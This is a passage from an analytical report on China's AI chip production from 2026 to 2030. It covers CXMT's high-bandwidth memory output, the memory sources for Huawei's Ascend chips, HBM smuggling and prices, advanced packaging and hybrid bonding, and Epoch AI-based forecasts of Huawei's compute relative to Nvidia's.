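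However, Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's HBM3 had slipped to the second half of 2026. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed the delay to technical barriers and official pressure to use Chinese suppliers. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 altogether, because its customers wanted a more competitive product for 2027.

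CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E by the end of August 2026, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). By late October, it had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One person who spoke to Reuters said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

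CXMT first produced HBM3E about 20 months after the American ban on HBM sales in December 2024. It had started developing the memory as early as 2024, so part of the work probably predates the ban. If the 2027 date holds, CXMT will reach useful volume more than two years after the ban. Parity is further off, since Samsung was already selling HBM4 and sending out samples of its successor in July 2026.

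Two smaller Chinese companies also make HBM. In Epoch AI's model, Wuhan-based XMC produces about a tenth as much as CXMT. Fujian Jinhua, which lost its American toolmakers in 2018, now makes HBM2E, a generation older than HBM3, but TrendForce describes its output as small and mainly for testing and niche uses.

### Huawei's four sources in 2026

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions that share the same processor dies. The 950DT has fast memory, and the 950PR has slower memory that is easier to get. Huawei also still makes the older 910C. Epoch AI estimated how many of each chip Huawei could produce in 2026 by estimating how much of each kind of memory it could obtain.

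| Memory | Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, including stacks saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 3.2 TB/s |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 4 TB/s |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 4 TB/s |
| Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 1.6 TB/s |

Chinese firms began with a stockpile of about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which they bought before the ban took full effect. Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of these stacks to Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the month between the ban's announcement and the date companies had to comply.

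Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 older 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Epoch AI also assumes that a fifth of packages fail, so Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

The other 150,000 come from smuggling, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put smuggled HBM into some of its 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. Huawei can't use the leftover stacks in the 950DT because they are too slow and hold only 16 GB each, while even the smaller version needs 24 GB stacks. In this model the stockpile runs out during 2026, so the source of 430,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips will be gone by 2027.

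The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are harder to reconcile with recent news. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Those chips would need about 1.2 million stacks, and a maker that only began limited production late in the year can't have supplied them. Huawei calls the 950DT's memory its own design but has not revealed who makes it. CXMT and XMC may have made more HBM earlier in 2026 than the press noticed, or Epoch AI's figure may be too high. Some 950DTs may also ship in 2027 or contain more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumes.

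### CXMT's wafers through 2028

Epoch AI's model of Chinese HBM relies on estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The model uses a five-month lag, so a year's chips come from wafers that CXMT started from August of the previous year through the following July.

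As a rough estimate, if a wafer holds 500 memory dies and a quarter of them end up in working eight-layer stacks, each wafer provides about 16 stacks. The table assumes that wafer starts rise steadily within each year and that yields stay at 25%.

| Year | Wafer starts a month at year-end | Wafers that become finished chips during the year | Working stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | About 100,000 | 1.6 million |
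| 2027 | 55,000 | About 385,000 | 6 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | About 725,000 | 11 million |

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's. With four stacks per chip and a fifth of packages failing, the 2026 row gives about 265,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. That estimate is reasonable if CXMT was putting thousands of wafers a month into HBM from the start of the year.

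At this pace, CXMT would need until 2028 to make about as many stacks in a year as Chinese firms stockpiled before the ban. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in one month equal about 15 months of CXMT's output at its end-of-2026 rate. If CXMT's yield reached 50% by 2028, it would make more than 22 million stacks that year from the same wafers.

Other estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity are higher. Digital Today reports that CXMT plans to switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, a fifth of its total. Wang and colleagues base their lower figure partly on documents that CXMT filed for its stock market listing. About 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, and the list of projects it will fund with the proceeds doesn't mention HBM. Because 60,000 is a target, the filings make the lower estimate more credible for 2026.

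CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. A worldwide shortage has raised memory prices so much that its operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary DRAM. A wafer moved to HBM yields less than a third as many bits and earns a lower margin. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT to switch anyway, and their forecast for 2027 and 2028 depends on it. If memory prices stay high and government pressure is weaker than they expect, CXMT could easily fall short of 100,000 wafers a month.

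### Smuggled memory

No one outside the trade knows how much HBM reaches China illegally. Epoch AI estimated the amount by taking two distributors suspected of involvement, treating any revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, and dividing it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It assigned 80% of the result to Huawei, enough memory for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. The method misses any HBM that other companies smuggled and counts any legitimate growth in the two distributors' sales as smuggling.

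The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte now looks low. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who said the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At the assumed price, a 24 GB stack would cost $360, which is consistent with the older figure. If the distributors had been charging close to $4,000, the same revenue would represent far fewer stacks. However, the broker was describing the price at the end of the chain, and distributors further up presumably charge less.

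Price also limits how much Huawei can rely on smuggling. The 80,000 chips would need about 400,000 stacks, which would cost $144 million at Epoch AI's price and $1.6 billion at the broker's. Many smuggled stacks also crack or warp before use, according to the report that Stan summarises, although it gives no failure rate. A buyer has no manufacturer to complain to, and supply can stop whenever the authorities close a route. Legal suppliers have also become less likely to ignore violations. Wang and colleagues argue that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have little reason to risk breaking the rules for Chinese customers when they can sell everything they make elsewhere.

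### Higher prices and customers who bring their own HBM

Chinese AI chips became much more expensive in 2026. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier. The price of its 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, and Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%. People in the industry blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese buyers were getting on the grey market at several times the price elsewhere.

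A 950DT with four stacks at $4,000 each would contain $16,000 of memory, more than 40% of its price. But HBM can't explain every price increase. The 950PR's price rose by about a third, from 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and Epoch AI believes it contains no HBM. Ordinary memory has also become scarce worldwide, and Chinese companies are competing for whatever AI chips they can get. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chipmaker, gave ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, processors it had meant to keep for itself.

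The clearest sign of scarcity came in early November. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the HBM themselves. Stan's second-hand account relies on anonymous smugglers and customers. If it is accurate, Huawei does not expect CXMT to supply enough HBM for its 2027 chips. Those customers would also bear the cost and legal risk of buying HBM on the grey market, and the number of 960DTs they receive would depend partly on how much they can find.

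### What the 950PR's slower memory can do

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a type of HBM that it designed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In a picture that appears to show the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The chip's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is also half that of the 910C, although both hold 128 GB. Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed something between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei.

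How much the slower memory matters depends on the chip's task. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then writes the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time (decode). The chip reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory in both stages. In prefill it can read them once and use them on thousands of tokens, but in decode it reads them again for every new token.

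Suppose a model with 100 billion one-byte weights runs on a single 950PR that performs a quadrillion operations per second. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes two seconds of arithmetic. Reading the 100 GB of weights at 1.6 terabytes per second takes only 0.06 seconds, so faster memory would hardly help. Each new token, however, takes 0.0002 seconds of arithmetic and still needs 0.06 seconds of reading, so the chip can generate at most 16 tokens per second for a single user. The limit is 40 on the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes per second.

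A company running a chatbot would serve many users at once, so each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. That narrows the difference between the two chips but doesn't remove it, because each chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which does the decoding. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, so the design is reasonable even for a company that can buy HBM.

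The split only works if Huawei has enough chips with fast memory to go with the ones with slow memory. The 950PR accounts for half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's figure and about 43% of their combined arithmetic speed, but less than a third of their combined memory bandwidth. A data centre full of 950PRs could process long documents quickly but would generate answers slowly.

Slower memory is a bigger handicap for developing models. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train models to reason, the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, so much of the work is decoding. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable both for this training and for serving leading models at scale. The 950PR partly refutes their view on serving, since prefill is a large share of that work, but their objection to using slower memory for reinforcement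 learning still looks right.

Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips with memory this slow, according to Epoch AI. Those plans could change if HBM stays scarce, because CXMT can already make LPDDR in volume and Huawei has shown that customers will pay for a chip that uses it. New model designs that read from memory less often would also make such chips more useful, although they would help Nvidia's customers too.

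## Packaging processors and memory together

Wherever Huawei gets its memory, a packaging company still has to join it to the processor dies. From 2023, a shortage of packaging seriously limited how many of its leading AI chips Nvidia could sell.

### From finished dies to a working chip

TSMC's CoWoS process, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", is named for the order of its steps. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, which usually contain only copper wiring and no transistors. Machines place tested processor dies and memory stacks on each interposer and melt tiny solder bumps to connect them. A resin fills the gaps so that the joints don't crack as the chip heats up. The packager then thins the wafer, cuts it into modules and solders each module to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the server. Finally, the packager adds a lid and tests the chip before shipping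 it.

Chip designers need this packaging because a lithography machine can't print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, an area engineers call a reticle. A chip with more processor area than that needs several dies side by side on an interposer.

A package usually can't be repaired, so one bad joint wastes every good part in it. Testing the parts first helps, but some faults appear only when the finished chip runs at full power. Huawei's 910C combines two processor dies with eight memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Huawei's packages fail, which would happen if each of these ten parts had a 97.8% chance of surviving assembly.

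Packaging failures therefore make Huawei's memory shortage worse. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei has to start about 540,000 910Cs to finish the 430,000 in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and the failures waste about 860,000 memory stacks. That is more than half of the 1.6 million stacks that CXMT's wafers could supply that year, by a rough estimate. Raising the yield to 90% would give Huawei 12.5% more chips from the same memory.

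### How CoWoS held Nvidia back

Few products used CoWoS packaging before demand for Nvidia's H100 took off in 2023. That September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. Almost three years later, TSMC's chief executive still described supply as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

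TSMC expanded its packaging capacity quickly in the meantime, but demand grew too. TechPowerUp reported in October 2024 that capacity would reach 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month that year and 80,000 in 2025. By June 2026, TrendForce was citing estimates of 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026. By these figures, capacity doubled about every 13 months.

| Expansion | Period | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
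| New packaging plant at Zhunan, Taiwan | Construction from 2020, opened June 2023 | 3 years |
| From 35,000–40,000 to 80,000 wafers a month | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 12 months |
| From 80,000 to 120,000–140,000 wafers a month | Late 2025 to late 2026 | 12 months |
| Display factory in Tainan, converted to make over 40,000 wafers a month | Bought August 2024, target late 2026 | 27 months |

Packaging capacity grows faster than wafer capacity because packaging features are micrometres wide, a thousand times coarser than a processor's, and the machines can go into existing buildings. TSMC bought the Tainan factory from the display maker Innolux, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* gives its target for late 2026. By contrast, TSMC's second Arizona wafer fab will have taken nearly five years.

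Outsiders have underestimated this growth. In June 2025 DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, about a third below the later estimates. TSMC raised its targets for 2026 and 2027 after urgent orders from customers such as Google, according to TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026).

More wafers do not mean proportionally more chips, however, because packages are getting larger. TSMC already makes five-reticle packages in volume and plans to reach 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028, Epoch AI reports. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 12 square interposers of five reticles, but only three of 14 reticles. TSMC would therefore need four times as many wafers to make the same number of the larger packages, although each would hold almost three times as much silicon. To waste less space at the wafer's round edge, TSMC is developing a version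 that uses panels instead, according to Zhang.

### Packaging outside TSMC

TrendForce estimates that outside packaging companies add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, which would bring the total close to 200,000. The largest, ASE, is also Taiwanese and would probably stop work in the same crisis as TSMC. Equipment orders suggest that outside packagers are still expanding. ASMPT's third-quarter results (2026) report record orders for machines that attach modules to substrates, mainly from the packaging partners of a leading logic customer, presumably TSMC. In October, SETN's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026) reported that TSMC was adding another CoWoS partner, apparently the American foundry GlobalFoundries.

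Amkor, an American company, already packages advanced chips in South Korea. In October 2024 it agreed to package chips for TSMC in Arizona. It broke ground on a plant there a year later and planned to start production in early 2028, more than three years after the agreement. Until plants like this open, most American-made AI wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Intel has used its own alternative, EMIB, in products since 2017. It replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so a large package doesn't need a large piece of silicon underneath. Intel opened an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico in January 2024. Samsung sells a process similar to CoWoS and in July 2024 announced an order from the Japanese company Preferred Networks to make and package a processor.

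Before either company can take over a chip designed for CoWoS, the connections on the dies must be matched to the new package, and the customer must test the result for months. TSMC's chief executive said in October 2026 that he believed no other company could make five-reticle packages in volume. The claim serves TSMC's interests, but Nvidia's continued dependence on TSMC supports it.

### Why packaging suits China

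Chip companies have outsourced packaging for decades because it needed more labour and less advanced equipment than making wafers. Much of the work went to China. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian became three of the country's largest packaging companies, partly by buying foreign ones. JCET bought Singapore's STATS ChipPAC in 2015, and Tongfu took control of AMD's packaging plants in China and Malaysia in 2016. China therefore had experienced engineers and foreign customers before the main export controls began.

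Packaging also avoids China's worst equipment problem. Interposer wires are hundreds of nanometres wide or more, so older DUV machines can print them in one exposure.

Huawei currently needs little packaging capacity by TSMC's standards. About 750,000 of its 2026 chips use HBM. Given the failure rate Epoch AI assumes, Huawei has to start about 940,000 packages to produce them. If each package needs an interposer the size of three reticles, about 16 interposers fit on a wafer, so Huawei needs fewer than 5,000 wafers a month. TSMC's capacity is about 25 times that.

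The next generations will be harder, because Huawei's plan to quadruple chip speed by 2028 relies mostly on larger packages. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, and the process is 20% denser, the 2028 chip (the Ascend 970) needs about 3.3 times as much processor silicon as the 950, or roughly 2,700 square millimetres, compared with about 1,700 in Nvidia's Blackwell. Chinese packagers would have to assemble more parts per package, and at the 97.8% survival rate per part, a package with 15 parts would succeed 72% of the time. Their long experience with ordinary packages is weak evidence that they can do this.

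### Hybrid bonding and its tools

Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon through flat copper pads, without solder. Machines press the polished surfaces together and heat them, which fuses the insulating layers and makes the copper pads expand into one another. Connections can then sit much closer together than solder bumps allow. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) gives a spacing of about 10 micrometres for some of the most advanced commercial processors and 1.5 micrometres for Huawei's new phone chip. He Tingbo leads Huawei's chip work, so these are the company's own figures. The smaller spacing allows about 44 times as many connections in the same area.

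Epoch AI lists the main steps and whether American export controls cover the machines.

| Step | Main toolmakers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly; Lam's machines are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Few restrictions |
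| Holding and aligning thin wafers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

"No" means the rules do not list that type of machine. An American toolmaker may still need a licence to sell it to a company on the Entity List, such as SMIC. But EV Group is Austrian and Besi is Dutch, and China is also developing substitutes, including a hybrid bonder that Naura showed in March 2026. The uncontrolled machines cover most of what a two-layer stack needs. A stack of three or more layers relies more on vertical holes through the silicon, where the controls are tighter.

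Besi's sales are the best public sign of Chinese demand for bonding machines. China's share of its revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, but this was partly because sales to Europe and America fell, and the share had already been 40% in early 2024. The full-year share barely moved, from 34% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to figures in *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). Orders from China are a clearer sign of growth. They rose 45% in 2025, to €262 million, and reached €112 million in the fourth quarter.

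Besi said that Chinese packaging companies were buying more because the country was building AI infrastructure. Its total orders have kept growing, reaching €342.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, almost double a year earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Chip company Besi sees order intake rise sharply*). However, Besi sells many kinds of assembly machine, and its hybrid bonders place single dies, whereas Huawei's stacking method bonds whole wafers. EV Group specialises in wafer bonding, but it is private and doesn't publish its sales. Besi's figures are therefore better evidence that China is expanding ordinary AI packaging than that it is preparing to stack processors.

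### LogicFolding in phone chips

Huawei's stacking method, LogicFolding, splits a normally flat circuit across two layers of silicon bonded face to face. Signals that would have crossed the chip along a long wire can instead travel a few micrometres to the other layer. SMIC still prints the transistors with the same DUV machines, but the chip fits more of them into each square millimetre of its footprint.

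The first chip to use it is the Kirin 2026, a phone processor that Huawei scheduled for release in September. According to He, it has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up about 54% from 155 million in its predecessor. Folding the whole chip into two layers would have doubled the density, but Huawei folded only the slowest signal paths. Epoch AI gives a density of 113 million for SMIC's process, lower than Huawei's figure for the predecessor, probably because the two count transistors differently. The percentage gain is therefore more useful than the absolute figures.

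He also reports that, at the speed of the previous chip, the AI processor inside the phone chip uses 66% less power, the graphics processor 58% less and the main CPU core 41% less on Huawei's own test. He attributes much of the saving to shorter wires, since moving signals takes more energy than switching transistors.

Most of the AI processor's power saving came from lowering its voltage and clock speed rather than from folding itself. A chip's power is roughly proportional to its switched capacitance (the charge its circuits move per volt in each cycle), the square of its voltage and its clock speed. Huawei lowered the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and the clock speed by 63%, which together should cut power by about 84%. The reported cut is only 66%, so the capacitance switched in each cycle must have more than doubled. Huawei had replaced one large core and two small ones with four large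 cores, so more hardware did the same work at a lower clock speed. Folding made room for the extra cores, but a denser ordinary process would have too.

The results also provide little information about heat in an AI chip, which runs close to full speed for most of its life. When Huawei ran the phone's AI processor at full speed, it was 141% faster than its predecessor but also used more power per square millimetre.

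### Why Ascend chips have to wait until 2030

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in the Ascend 990 in about 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. The main obstacle is yield. Whole-wafer bonding joins the dies before the wafers are cut, so a good die can be bonded to a bad one, and a stack works only if both dies do. If 70% of phone dies work, as Epoch AI assumes, about 49% of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect density, about 12% of stacks would work with 400 mm² dies like those in the Ascend 950, and about 1% with 800 mm² dies, not counting bonding failures.

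Huawei could avoid some of this loss by testing dies and bonding only the good ones. But He says that machines that place single dies are accurate only to about a micrometre, too coarse for the connections LogicFolding needs. Spare cores would let Huawei use some damaged stacks, though probably not enough to make large folded chips practical soon.

Heat is the other obstacle, because heat from one layer has to pass through the other. A phone chip draws perhaps ten watts and an Ascend hundreds, so Huawei can learn first on small, cool phone chips, which it sells in the tens of millions. He says that the 2027 phone chip already has connections one micrometre apart, and he expects the spacing to shrink to 0.72 micrometres within three years.

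Nvidia will probably stack processor layers before Huawei does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chip in 2028, with layers made on a much denser TSMC process. Huawei will rely on larger packages and on connecting more chips until 2030. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* that Huawei is moving the optical links close to the processors in its Ascend 960 systems.

LogicFolding also uses as much silicon as a flat design with the same number of transistors. It could make each Ascend faster, but it would not help SMIC print more transistors a month. If wafers become China's main limit later in the decade, folding will do little to relieve it.

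### Which stage sets the pace

For Nvidia and its American rivals, packaging was the main limit in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 it was one of several. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's two newest processes and its packaging were all in short supply. TrendForce expected the packaging shortfall to narrow from about 20% in June to 10% by the end of the year and to improve further in 2027.

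Wafers will probably replace packaging as the tighter limit. TSMC had reached, or was about to reach, 180,000 3-nanometre wafer starts per month, sooner than the market expected, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). Yet TSMC's chief executive said that the shortage of advanced wafers was far larger than outsiders imagined, as TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026) reported in July. The extra 3-nanometre fab that TSMC approved in October will not reach volume production until 2028, and packaging capacity could double before then.

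Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* that Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. At 12 packages a wafer, that would be about ten million packages, well above the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Some of those wafers will become chips in 2027 or go to other products, and buyers tend to book more than they need during a shortage. But the difference is large enough to also suggest that processor wafers or memory, not packaging, limit Nvidia's 2026 shipments.

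Memory supply limits China's AI chip production in 2026, and wafer supply may limit it later in the decade. Packaging matters there mainly because failed packages waste memory and processors. Packaging could itself become a limit in 2028, when Huawei needs packages much larger than any its suppliers now make in volume.

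## How much of the cut-off supply China can replace, and by when

Wafers, memory and packaging each cap the number of AI chips China can make, and the lowest cap sets the total. For one type of chip, the number a company can finish in a year is

*N* = *y* × min(*D*/*d*, *M*/*m*, *P*)

where *D* is the number of good processor dies it can get and *d* the number in each chip, *M* is the number of working memory stacks and *m* the number in each chip, *P* is the number of packages its packagers can start, and *y* is the share of packages that work. Multiplying *N* by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the compute in H100e.

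Logic dies, memory and packaging can limit chip output to very different degrees, as Huawei's Ascend 950DT shows. Suppose SMIC spends 20,000 wafers a month on this chip in 2026, a third of its estimated advanced capacity, and gets 50 good dies from each wafer. It would make 12 million dies a year, enough for 6 million chips with two dies each. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese HBM implies about 1.2 million stacks for Huawei, enough for only 300,000 chips with four stacks each. Huawei's packagers handled more chips than that in 2025, so packaging is not the tightest limit. If a fifth of the packages fail, Huawei finishes 240,000 chips. Doubling the memory supply would double that total, but another 20,000 wafers a month would not increase it.

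In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast the same imbalance for 2026. They expected Chinese memory to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's older 910C chips. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if it had unlimited memory.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

The Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, so the gap between the companies is much wider in compute than in number of chips.

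| | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1.07 million | About 0.5 | 0.54 million |
| Ascend 910C | 0.43 million | About 0.8 | 0.34 million |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | About 0.6 | 0.88 million |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | About 3.9 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as fast, so its total compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the end of Epoch AI's confidence range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

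A large part of Huawei's 880,000 H100e depends on foreign memory. Without the 910Cs and the 80,000 950DTs that use it, Huawei would have about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. That figure still includes the 750,000 950PRs, which have slower memory.

Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on how many AI chips it sells. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, when it shipped about 812,000. At the same revenue per chip, $12 billion would mean 1.3 million chips. A total of 1.5 million is plausible because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which cost less than the 910C. However, prices rose sharply during the year, which suggests a lower number.

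### Forecasts to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI first estimated how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. This estimate excludes stockpiles, smuggling and chips like the 950PR, so it starts in 2026 with only the 240,000 chips in the example above.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | Under 4% |
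| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 0.12 million | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, but its share only doubles because Nvidia's output more than quadruples, to nearly 100 million H100 equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence range, Nvidia's output remains more than 20 times Huawei's.

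Epoch AI included the smuggling case to test the limits, not as a prediction. At its assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion. At the $4,000 a unit that a Shenzhen broker quoted in Stan's article, it would cost roughly $300–450 billion, depending on the capacity of each stack. Smuggling on that scale would take a noticeable share of the world's HBM away from Nvidia and its rivals, who would certainly object.

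For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will be starting two million memory wafers a month by the end of the year and using 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, and that each generation will be twice as fast as the last, as Huawei promises. An Ascend 980 would then be worth about four H100s, compared with about one for the Ascend 960, which Huawei is due to make in 2028. Faster chips therefore account for a factor of four in the 12- to 18-fold rise in output between 2028 and 2030, and making more chips accounts for the remaining factor of 3 to 4.5.

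Both factors look high. The research firm Citrini, cited by Tom's Hardware, forecasts 1.41 million Chinese memory wafers a month in 2030, which would reduce Epoch AI's result to about 8 to 13 million H100e. Patel and colleagues had earlier expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, about half of the 950,000 that Citrini forecasts for it. The faster chips would also need a larger supply of advanced wafers than Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027, although SMIC's capacity will probably grow by 2030.

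### From scarce memory to slower chips

Epoch AI also treated the gap in total compute between Nvidia and Huawei as the product of two gaps, one in how much usable HBM each company gets and one in how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
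| Total compute | About 200× | About 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

In 2026, memory explains most of the gap. By 2028 CXMT and its smaller rival XMC should make far more HBM, with better yields, but Nvidia plans for its chips to do far more arithmetic per gigabyte. Epoch AI's central guess for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra is 38 petaflops in a low-precision format, with 256 GB of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 should manage about 4 petaflops with 288 GB. The Nvidia chip would therefore do roughly ten times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM.

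Epoch AI describes this as the constraint shifting from memory supply to chip performance. The shift is only partial, because the two factors are nearly equal in 2028. Epoch AI still treats memory as the limit on the number of Ascends through 2028, so twice as much HBM would give Huawei twice as many chips. But even if Huawei obtained as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028, it would have about a ninth of Nvidia's compute.

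Huawei could respond by putting less memory or more processor silicon in each chip. Either would raise its compute per gigabyte but require more processor wafers for the same amount of memory, so wafer supply might become the tighter limit on production. Stacking processor layers will not help Ascend chips before 2030.

### How far to trust the model

Many of Epoch AI's inputs are guesses, including the number of wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, the amount of smuggling, and Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM. Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 because other Chinese designers will probably buy more.

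Timing affects the 2026 figure more than any of these. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the published wafer estimates only at the end of each year, then adds the five-month lag between wafer and finished chip. Together these assumptions cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, Huawei would have 720,000 more 950DTs in 2026, and its output would be about 5.4% of Nvidia's. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, which is closer to recent news reports, the figure would be 3.3%.

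The 2026 conclusion therefore holds even if the estimates behind it are far off. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 are less certain because errors in memory supply, yield and chip speed multiply. Nvidia's output is also uncertain. Reports of Rubin Ultra's memory have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB, and the more memory each chip uses, the fewer chips Nvidia can make from the same memory supply.

Huawei's plans have also changed since Epoch AI built its model. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) adds that the 960DT is coming three quarters early and that Huawei admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

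The 960DT's earlier launch may not add any compute. The chip has 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026, but it is only about twice as fast. When HBM is the limit, Huawei therefore gets about a third less compute from each gigabyte it puts into a 960DT than from one it puts into the smaller 950DT. Most of the 960DT's memory is reportedly South Korean, so the number Huawei can make in 2027 also depends heavily on smuggling.

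### Counting memory bandwidth

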